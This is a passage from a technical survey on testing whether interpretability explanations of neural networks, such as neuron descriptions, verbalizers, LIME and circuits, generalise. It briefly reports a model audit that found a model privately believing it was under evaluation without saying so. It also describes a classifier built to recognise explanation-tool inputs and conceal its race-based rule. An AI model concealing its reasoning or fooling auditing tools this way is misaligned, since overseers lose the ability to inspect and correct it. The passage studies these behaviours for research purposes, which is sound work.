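A member of Bills's group found a GPT-2 neuron for "don't stop" and was the first to notice that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the similar example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier that predicts whether a text activates the feature. Recall is the share of activating texts that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the texts it picks out that activate the feature. The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it also picks out "stop" after other words. "'Stop' after 'don't'" has high precision, but it misses "stop" after "won't", so its recall is low.

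Whether a test reveals these errors depends on which texts it uses. Suppose a collection has 10,000 texts. 60 contain "don't stop", 40 contain "won't stop", 300 contain "stop" in other contexts, and the rest don't contain the word. The feature activates on the 100 texts that contain "don't stop" or "won't stop". The table gives the accuracy of three descriptions when a researcher tests them on only those 100 texts, and when the researcher adds 100 texts that don't activate the feature.

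| Description | Activating texts only | With 100 random texts added | With 100 near misses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 98.5% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The near misses all contain "stop" in the wrong context, but only about three of the 100 random texts do. The broad description is therefore hardly penalized on random texts, where it beats the narrow one by a wide margin. On near misses, it does no better than chance.

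Bills's procedure mixed strongly activating texts with random ones and scored every token. Even an activating text contains many tokens on which the neuron should not fire, so a description such as "all words" would fail. But if a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" would still score well, because nearly every "stop" in those texts would follow one of those words.

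*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five more scores for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. In detection, a language model reads the description and a whole text, then judges whether the feature activates anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, some words in the text are marked, and the model judges whether the feature activates on those words. In both, the model gives one yes-or-no answer instead of a number for every token. A description can score well on detection if it identifies the right kind of text but the wrong word in it, a mistake that fuzzing is better at catching. Neither score catches a description that is too broad unless the non-activating examples include texts that closely resemble the activating ones.

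The choice of metric also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposed two sanity checks for metrics. Both start with labels that record which inputs contain a concept. One check randomly removes half of the positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other adds as many false positive labels as there were true ones to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound metric's score should fall in both cases, but the scores of many commonly used metrics hardly changed.

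For example, suppose a description correctly identifies all 100 activating texts in the collection of 10,000. The removal lowers recall to 0.5 and leaves precision at 1, while the addition lowers precision to 0.5 and leaves recall at 1. Accuracy over the whole collection drops only to 99.5% after the removal and 99% after the addition, because the feature is inactive on almost all the texts. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls to 0.67 in both cases.

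### Confident descriptions that failed

A description can pass a good test on one dataset and still be wrong about the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences from each of four datasets that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another could have an equally obvious, unrelated theme.

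Bolukbasi's group traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English sentences. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is m + d, where m measures how much a sentence is about music and d how much it is about dates. In a dataset where every sentence has about the same d, the sentences that activate the neuron most will all be about music, so a researcher will conclude that it is a music neuron. Tests on held-out sentences from that dataset will support this conclusion. In a dataset where only d varies, the same neuron will look like a date neuron. The group found the same effect for combinations of neurons, so choosing a different direction in the activations doesn't avoid it.

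Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They read each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to a certain concept. A description is therefore wrong when the neuron is silent on an input that refers to the concept, or active on one that doesn't. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and changing a neuron rarely, if ever, changed the model's behaviour in the way its description implied.

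A description can fail in these ways and still get a high simulation score. The score measures how well the description predicts activations on a particular mixture of texts, but an "all and only" claim also covers inputs that are rare in that mixture, which is where a slightly too broad or too narrow description goes wrong.

### Do neurons have one main job?

Researchers have recently become much more optimistic about interpreting neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Cammarata says the 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

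The 90% comes from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits", and it depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, and its weaker activations extend to voyages in general and to steam engines. Counting these as one thing or three is a judgement about how to group texts. A prediction score doesn't measure whether a neuron responds to only one thing, since a description with three parts could predict the neuron perfectly.

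The main held-out tests are in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire. The researchers had AI agents experiment on the neurons of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write descriptions of them. They then used a judge model to test the descriptions in three ways.

- The judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
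- It simulated the neuron token by token where activations were strong. The researchers measured how much damage the model suffered when they ablated the neuron, and how much of it the simulated activations repaired. They repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
- It wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The repair test is harder to pass than a correlation, because the simulated numbers have to work inside the model. The written texts are new inputs rather than a random sample from the corpus. They show that the description contains enough information to activate the neuron, but they can't show that nothing else activates it. A writer who knew only "the word 'stop'" would eventually write "don't stop".

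The 95% is less impressive than it looks because random text is the easy comparison in the table above. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 of every 100 passages, and a judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 495, so only about one in six of its picks would be right. Near misses would probably lower that fraction further.

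Tigges's group also describes neurons mainly by their strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and argues that these account for most of a neuron's influence. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and measured what share of neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which is still nearly three times the 7.8% for Goodfire's model. A description that covers only the strongest few percent of activations may therefore leave out more of a neuron's influence in other models.

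At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses more by intervening, switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, than by predicting activations on held-out text. Their result is also compatible with a neuron that contributes "cat" on some inputs and "car" on others, since that neuron never contributes both at once.

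Even a perfect prediction of activations could miss a neuron's effect on the output, as one of their neurons in Llama 3.1 8B shows. It promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, but the automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. OpenAI gave a simpler example in 2023. A neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and a description of its inputs fits both equally well.

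### Describing activations in words

Some newer tools describe what the activations contain on a single input. They use a second language model, the verbalizer, which receives activations from the model under study (the target) and produces text. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbalizer while it processes a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) also trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations.

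A verbalizer may answer correctly from what it learned in its own training, without revealing anything about the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether these tools convey anything that a reader couldn't get from the input text. In one of their tasks, the target processes a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. The verbalizer could find "dollar" in the target's activations, or it could find only "United States" and supply "dollar" from its own training.

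Their control removes the activations. An untrained copy of the same model receives the input text and the question, and answers directly. The results below are averaged over six kinds of facts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst despite lenient marking. It produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer, and Li's group counted Patchscopes as correct if any of those outputs contained the answer.

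The control shows that these benchmarks can't establish that a tool reads the target's knowledge, though LIT may still do so sometimes. With Llama, LIT was significantly better than the text-only control at naming the sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76) but significantly worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the input for a verbalizer to work this way. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary language model. This method scored 0.82 on currencies, where LIT scored 0.79, and 0.58 on athletes' positions, where LIT scored 0.66. A verbalizer could therefore achieve much of its performance by recovering the input text and answering from general knowledge.

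The decisive test is to make the verbalizer and the target disagree. When Li's group gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target lacked, the verbalizer made up answers from that knowledge and attributed them to the target. This is close to memorization, because the verbalizer's stored facts match the target's on a benchmark of common knowledge but fail when the target's facts differ. Withholding the question is a partial safeguard. The tool in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) turns an activation into text without access to what a reader will later ask, so the question can't suggest an answer.

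Natural language autoencoders take this approach further. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

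Since the two models learn together, they could come to rely on wording that misleads everyone else. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the descriptions to a judge, a separate language model that saw neither the original text nor the activation. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, the judge correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text's topic, tense and other features. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

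A vague description of the topic might be enough for many of these questions, so they added near misses. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share almost everything except the answer to "Who lent the book?" For such pairs, they compared the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer y after reading the right description and after reading the description of the other text:

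log [ p(y | matching description) / p(y | near-miss description) ]

A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores 0. In the autoencoders that Lek's group trained, the score started between 0.6 and 1.1 and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates. By then, the matching description made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable as the near miss did, so the descriptions contain information about the particular input.

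The descriptions also contain many invented claims. Lek and colleagues split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text. In Anthropic's four released autoencoders, between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are false, but "Gellell" and "Ellzell" look enough like "Grizzell" to help a model reconstruct the activation, and training rewards only the reconstruction. In three models that the group trained, invention and bad writing both increased as reconstruction improved.

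These percentages measure agreement with the text, not with the model. If a model internally represents that it may be under evaluation and the text doesn't mention this, a true description of that representation will also be unsupported by the text. The misnamed singer is a clear error, but some of the other unsupported claims could be correct. A reader can't tell which from the description alone, so they have to check important claims by another method, as Anthropic did in its audit.

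### Local explanations

Another family of explanations covers only a single prediction, such as why a network judged one film review to be negative. The best-known tool of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME creates variations ("neighbours") of the input x, for example by deleting words at random. It runs the network f on each neighbour z, and fits a simple rule g to the results by minimizing

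Σ π(z) ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g),

where π(z) is larger for neighbours that are more similar to x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated rules. The rule is usually a weighted sum, in which each word has one weight.

Consider a network that gives a review 1 for "good", −1 for "not good", −1 for "bad", 1 for "not bad", and 0 if it contains neither adjective. To explain the score for "not good", LIME can delete either word, both or neither. If the four versions count equally, the best weighted sum is 0.5 − 1 × (not) + 0 × (good), where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The sum gets the sign right for both "not good" and "good", and a reader will conclude that "not" lowers this network's score. For the review "not bad", the same sum predicts −0.5, but the network gives 1. If LIME explains that review separately, it gives "not" a weight of +1.

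Both explanations summarize their own neighbours reasonably well, but they are unreliable for other reviews, and the fit doesn't show how far from its original review each one holds. Testing an explanation on fresh neighbours of the same review would only show whether LIME had sampled enough of them.

Jeffrey Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, worked out when local explanations can be expected to carry over. They measure how well an explanation fitted at one point predicts the network at a point nearby, averaged over m examples, and bound how much worse this can be for new examples. The bound grows with the complexity of the permitted rules multiplied by a factor ρ, which measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap:

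ρ = ∫ √( (1/m) Σᵢ pᵢ(x)² ) dx

Here pᵢ(x) is the probability density with which the method samples the point x as a neighbour of example i. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, ρ is 1. If none overlap, ρ is √m, or 10 for 100 examples. For simple rules such as weighted sums, the complexity term shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so with separate neighbourhoods the growth in ρ cancels it and more data doesn't improve the guarantee. The explanation is then a lookup table with one entry for every neighbourhood. Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, but a simple rule usually fits each of them less well. The result is only an upper bound, so explanations may carry over better than it guarantees.

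Someone who wants to hide a network's behaviour can exploit the artificial neighbours. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that neighbours made by random changes often don't resemble real data, and that a classifier can learn to recognize them. For realistic inputs, their system used a biased rule, such as predicting from race alone whether a defendant would reoffend. It switched to a harmless rule, based on an irrelevant feature, when an input looked artificial. Since most of LIME's neighbours looked artificial, its explanations largely pointed to the irrelevant feature and concealed the role of race.

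Those explanations would have passed a test on held-out neighbours, because LIME makes these the same way as the neighbours it fitted the explanations to, but they would have failed on held-out records of real defendants. The system's answers for real defendants follow race, so a rule that gives race little weight gets many of them wrong.

### Comparing explanations from two halves of the data

Researchers can also look for memorization by splitting the inputs at random, building one explanation from each half and comparing the two. For the network that adds two digits, lookup tables built from two separate sets of 30 pairs have no entries in common, while an explainer who finds the rule will find the same rule in both halves.

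Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, applied this test to image classifiers. Their explanations are minimal sets of concepts. One type of set is enough to preserve the network's answer when the researchers erase all other concepts from its activations. For an image of a ship, "harbour" alone may be enough. The other type changes the answer when erased. A single image can have hundreds of such sets, so the researchers look for sets that recur in many images with the same outcome, such as all correctly classified images of cats.

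They randomly split the images for each outcome in half and took the K most frequent explanations from each half, with K between 1 and 5. The score is the number of explanations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of five share four explanations, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. Two explanations that differ by a single concept count as different, which lowers the score for longer explanations. In most cases, the most frequent explanations were the same in both halves. With thousands of possible sets of concepts, this is very unlikely to happen by chance.

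An explanation could also recur because it fits every image, whatever the network's answer. Canizales and colleagues checked for this by mixing images with different outcomes and found each explanation then applied to a much smaller share of them. The frequent explanations are therefore specific to an outcome as well as stable.

Agreement between halves still can't expose an error that affects both. In one model, the single concepts "fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations that covered the most satellite images of annual crops. The network may rely on something resembling these concepts, or the method may be measuring them badly, in which case it will do so equally in each half. The BERT neurons would pass this test too, because two random halves of a dataset that varies only in how musical its sentences are would both yield a music neuron.

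## Does it still hold when the kind of input changes?

If a source never produces some kind of input, held-out inputs from that source won't include it either. For example, if a dataset has no sentence in which two people's names both appear twice, a random split of it can't test what the network does with such a sentence. In the risk formula, μ is the distribution that produced the data, and a held-out test estimates an explanation's error over μ. A kind of input that makes up 1% of μ can add at most 0.01 to the error rate, even if the explanation is wrong every time, and a kind that never occurs in μ adds nothing. Biderman and colleagues adopt a requirement from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn that a theory's consequences extend beyond the observations it was designed to explain. One way to apply this requirement is to test an explanation under distribution shift.

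### Simplified attention on nested brackets

One way to explain a network is to simplify part of it and describe what remains. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran networks simplified in this way and compared their outputs with the original's on several kinds of input.

The original models were two-layer transformers that learned to complete strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{}). The training set contained 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The tests counted only closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their matching opening brackets.

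Each layer has one attention head, which computes a query vector and a key vector at every position. The head takes the dot product of a position's query with the key at that position and each earlier one, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix information from those positions. The first layer appears to compute each bracket's nesting depth, and the second seems to use that depth to find the bracket that needs closing. Friedman's group simplified the second layer's attention in three ways.

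- Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings vary most. The researchers kept the first few directions and discarded the rest.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring key. It uses no data.

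| Test strings | Original network | Four directions kept | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern of opening and closing, new bracket types | Perfect | Almost 100% agreement with the original | Close agreement |
| Unfamiliar pattern | Nearly perfect | Clear divergence | Close agreement |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% correct | Clear divergence | Slightly more accurate than the original |

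The four-directional version would have passed a held-out test on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it underestimated the network's accuracy: the network still got nearly everything right. Clustering produced the same kind of gap.

Both methods keep what varies most in the sample and lose finer distinctions. In these networks, one prominent direction encodes whether the depth is odd or even. Suppose a simplified network keeps only that direction and has to close a bracket at depth 4 after another pair has opened and closed inside it at depth 6. Both depths are even, so the two opening brackets look the same, and the network wrongly picks the more recent one. It would not make this mistake on strings that never go two levels deeper before returning. When the original networks failed at moderate depths, they also tended to attend to brackets two levels away from the right one, and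 a simplified version with eight directions reproduced this. But at depths 11 and 12, the original networks often succeeded where the eight-direction version failed.

Fitting the simplification to more varied strings might help, since the sample contained no depths beyond 10, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough. A network may represent a feature weakly because the feature is rare or hard to compute. A method that ranks directions by how much they vary will then drop that feature, even if the network depends on it.

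One-hot attention errs in the opposite direction. Suppose the head gives a weight of 0.4 to the correct opening bracket, which is round, and 0.2 to each of three square ones. The mixture is 60% square, so the network may close the wrong type. One-hot attention takes only the round bracket and gets the answer right. At greater depths, the original network did spread more of its attention over other brackets, even when the highest weight was on the right one. Since one-hot attention uses no data, it can't have memorized any. So when an explanation fails on a new kind of input, the cause may be an assumption that was harmless on the old inputs rather than memorization.

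The researchers repeated the experiment with larger transformers that predicted the next character of code. They trained them on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then simplified one attention head at a time. When the original network predicted correctly, the simplified networks agreed with it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

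The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. The worst case was a head that seems to copy a name by finding where it appeared earlier. With 16 directions kept, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. An ordinary held-out test would have shown that this simplification was poor, but not how much worse it became in the unfamiliar languages.

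### A circuit for one kind of sentence

Researchers have tested one circuit on more kinds of input than perhaps any other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification. They proposed that the model follows three steps:

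1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that John has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this to reduce later heads' attention to John, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Of the other heads, some support these, some replace them if they fail, and some make the correct answer less likely.

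To test the circuit, the researchers disabled the other heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three different names. This average removes information about which name appeared twice but keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the prediction that a name comes next. The circuit they tested was therefore 26 heads plus averages taken from particular templates, and those averages may be wrong for other kinds of sentences.

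Wang's group measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for Mary minus its score for John before it converts scores into probabilities. The full model averaged 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, achieving 87% of the model's performance. But the researchers also searched for sets of circuit heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, and found some that made the two differ by up to 3.09.

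Wang and colleagues also used the three-step account to predict how the model would handle a new kind of prompt. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the model gave John a higher probability than Mary rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also didn't test the circuit itself on these prompts.

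In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) built three sets of 200 prompts, with Mary's name appearing once in the first set, twice in the second and three times in the third. The table gives the average logit differences.

| Mentions of Mary | GPT-2 small | Wang's circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
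| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The explanation in words, the circuit and the model all behave differently when both names appear twice. The explanation's three steps remove both names and leave no answer. The model still favours Mary, with about 89% confidence. The circuit is more decisive than the model and almost always right.

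The circuit does so well because the ablation procedure points it to the answer. In the original sentences, the second "John" is the only repeated name, so Wang's circuit lets only that word pass information to the heads that detect repetition. Mean ablation blocks the corresponding paths from every other word, including the second "Mary". The circuit therefore always suppresses John. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to John.

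Nainani's group then traced a new circuit for each kind of prompt. Both used the same 26 heads, with 10 more connections for the second mention of Mary and another 10 for the third. The new circuits reached a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. Wang's explanation had identified all the important heads, but its account of how they interact failed on a sentence with three added words. Nainani and colleagues also found that the model does better when Mary's name comes first, although the original three steps don't take name order into account. An early head mostly attends to whichever name appeared first, which may be how the model chooses between two repeated names.

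### What the average score hides

The 87% depends on several choices about how to run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed these choices one at a time while keeping Wang's circuit the same. The median score rose well above 100% when they ablated individual connections, instead of whole heads, at the positions the circuit specifies. Replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every word position lowered the scores further. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

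The score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 294%, because the circuit scores 500% on the second prompt. Wang's group used the first method, which lets prompts where the circuit is too strong offset prompts where it is too weak. Miller and colleagues found that scores on single prompts varied so widely that the middle half of them could span 50 percentage points. A comparison between familiar and shifted inputs is therefore useful only if the researcher keeps the procedure fixed and reports the spread.

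uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases instead of the average. They measured how far the circuit's output probabilities q were from the model's probabilities p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is 0 when the circuit's predictions match the model's exactly. If the model were certain of a word and the circuit gave that word a probability of 55%, the divergence would be about 0.6. The tests also covered a circuit that completes a year range with a later year ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17") and one that names the next parameter in the description of a Python function. For each task, the tests used a million sampled pairs of inputs, one to run and one to supply the activations outside the circuit.

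| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Function parameters | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

A divergence of 8.83 would result if the model were certain of a word and the circuit gave that word a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The failures came from ordinary sentences within the task. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital, and the text breaks off after "Steven gave a kiss to". The model predicts "Alicia", but the circuit predicts "Steven".

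In the table, the two sentences of each indirect-object pair mention the same place and object. When the researchers mixed places and objects freely, the average divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15. They justify this harsher test by noting that Wang's three steps don't involve places or objects, so changing these outside the circuit shouldn't matter. The circuit did especially badly with "kiss" and "necklace", and the researchers suspect that heads outside it become active in romantic contexts. That can't fully explain the failures, because four of the ten worst cases in the mixed test involved a basketball. The dataset contains only eight objects, so the circuit could do even worse with others.

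The circuit for later years held up much better. Even on its ten worst inputs in the mixed test, its most likely answer matched the model's. Those inputs were obviously difficult because their start years came late in a century, such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, while the activations from outside the circuit came from a year ending in 01, which allows almost any answer.

An average can also hide how poorly an explanation matches the model on inputs the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 indirect-object prompts, and GPT-2 small got 884 of them wrong. They tested Wang's circuit and three circuits found by automated methods. Under mean ablation, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The only possible answers were the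 two names, so whenever a circuit failed to reproduce an error, it gave the correct name.

Wang's circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers and 15.2% of its errors, or about 98.8% of all its answers. The explanation "the model names the other person" would match 99.1% of all answers but none of the errors. High overall agreement on this task is therefore weak evidence that a circuit describes this particular model.

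The model's errors tend to be narrow decisions that small changes can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally narrow correct answers, the gap in how well circuits matched them shrank on several other tasks, but it remained for every circuit they had tested on this one. But on the function-parameter task, one automated circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers, though both rates are mediocre.

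Zhang's group recovered some of the missing errors by searching for heads to add to Wang's circuit. They chose 63 combinations of a head and a word position. On 26,000 fresh prompts, which included 225 errors, the larger circuit matched 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same structure matched at most 41.3% of the errors, so the improvement depended on which heads they added, not only on the circuit's size.

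Some of the added heads carry information about the object. The researchers took 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced and replaced the information those heads took from the object with what they would have taken from "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The circuit switched to the correct name in 107 cases. This fits the earlier failures on kisses and basketballs, and it means Wang's three steps leave out something the model uses. The effect was hard to see on average because it rarely changes which name is chosen.

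### Guarantees over a set of inputs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many independent samples are needed to put an upper bound on a circuit's divergence in bad cases. With 1,049 samples, for example, the sixth-largest divergence has a 95% probability of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This guarantee applies only to inputs from the same source as the samples, and it doesn't limit how large the divergence can be in the worst 1% of them.

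Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit matches a network everywhere in a continuous region. Write f for the network, f_C for the circuit with everything outside it fixed, and x₁ to x_k for the chosen inputs. The requirement is

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of some xⱼ.

A circuit can match the network at the chosen inputs but fail at nearby ones. Suppose the network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) and the circuit keeps only the first term. At the chosen input (1, 0.4), both give 1. At (1, 0.6), the network gives 1.1 and the circuit still gives 1. If ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, the circuit passes at the chosen input but fails in the region around it, because the error of 0.1 exceeds δ.

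To check the whole region, the researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. They then use software that proves limits on a network's outputs to bound the difference between the two halves' outputs. Their search starts from the full network and removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual approach of checking sampled inputs, on small image classifiers for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and aircraft taxiing. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling met the requirement throughout the region, depending on the dataset. All the proved circuits did, by design, and they were only slightly larger, averaging about 19 components on the everyday objects, compared with about 16. On that dataset, the proofs took roughly 50 minutes per circuit,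 while sampling took a quarter of a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current proof methods can't yet handle the largest models. The regions are also small neighbourhoods of known images, so a photograph of the same object from another angle would usually be outside them.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about the data used to find the circuit. Their method repeatedly deletes each example with probability p, runs an ordinary circuit-finding algorithm on what is left, and counts how often the algorithm selects each component. If it selects a component in more than a fraction τ of the runs, the component is in the circuit. If it leaves the component out in more than a fraction τ, the component is certified as outside. Otherwise the method makes no decision. With high confidence, the decisions it does make would stay the same after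 any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is the whole-number part of

log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

If τ is 0.95 and p is 0.9, the ratio is 5.67, so the guarantee covers any five changes, but if p is 0.5, it covers none. To get the five-change guarantee, the algorithm must repeatedly reach nearly the same decision from about a tenth of the examples. This is much stricter than requiring agreement between two halves.

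A lookup table would fail this test because deleting an example would delete its entry. In a circuit for recognizing African crocodiles, the method kept a component for teeth and dropped one for birds, which some of the photographs had presumably introduced. But if every photograph showed a crocodile beside water, a component for water could pass. The guarantee covers a few edits to the dataset, but it doesn't cover a new kind of image or whether the circuit matches the network.

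The evidence about new kinds of image is experimental. On four datasets of unusual or altered images, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons, which is a good sign that they had dropped accidental features of the photographs. But a circuit can be accurate without being faithful to the network. Wang's circuit became less faithful on the altered prompts because it got more of them right than the model did. To rule this out, Anani and colleagues would need to show that their circuits make the same mistakes as the network.

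### Probes, features and steering vectors

Probes can fail on new kinds of input too, because a probe may rely on something that happens to accompany the property in its training data. Sparse autoencoder features might seem to protect against this, because a probe that uses a few recognizable features could rely on fewer accidental signals.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing probes built on autoencoder features with simple baselines, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. They did this under four difficult conditions, including a shift between the training and test inputs. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods brought no consistent improvement. A clearly labelled feature is therefore not necessarily more reliable on new inputs than an unlabelled direction.

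The features an autoencoder learns depend on the text it is trained on. Kissane and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the refusal direction, a direction in a chat model's activations that influences whether it refuses a harmful request. An autoencoder trained on chat conversations could describe this direction with a few relevant features, while one trained on general text did much worse. The model was the same in both cases, so the second autoencoder lacked a refusal feature because of its training data.

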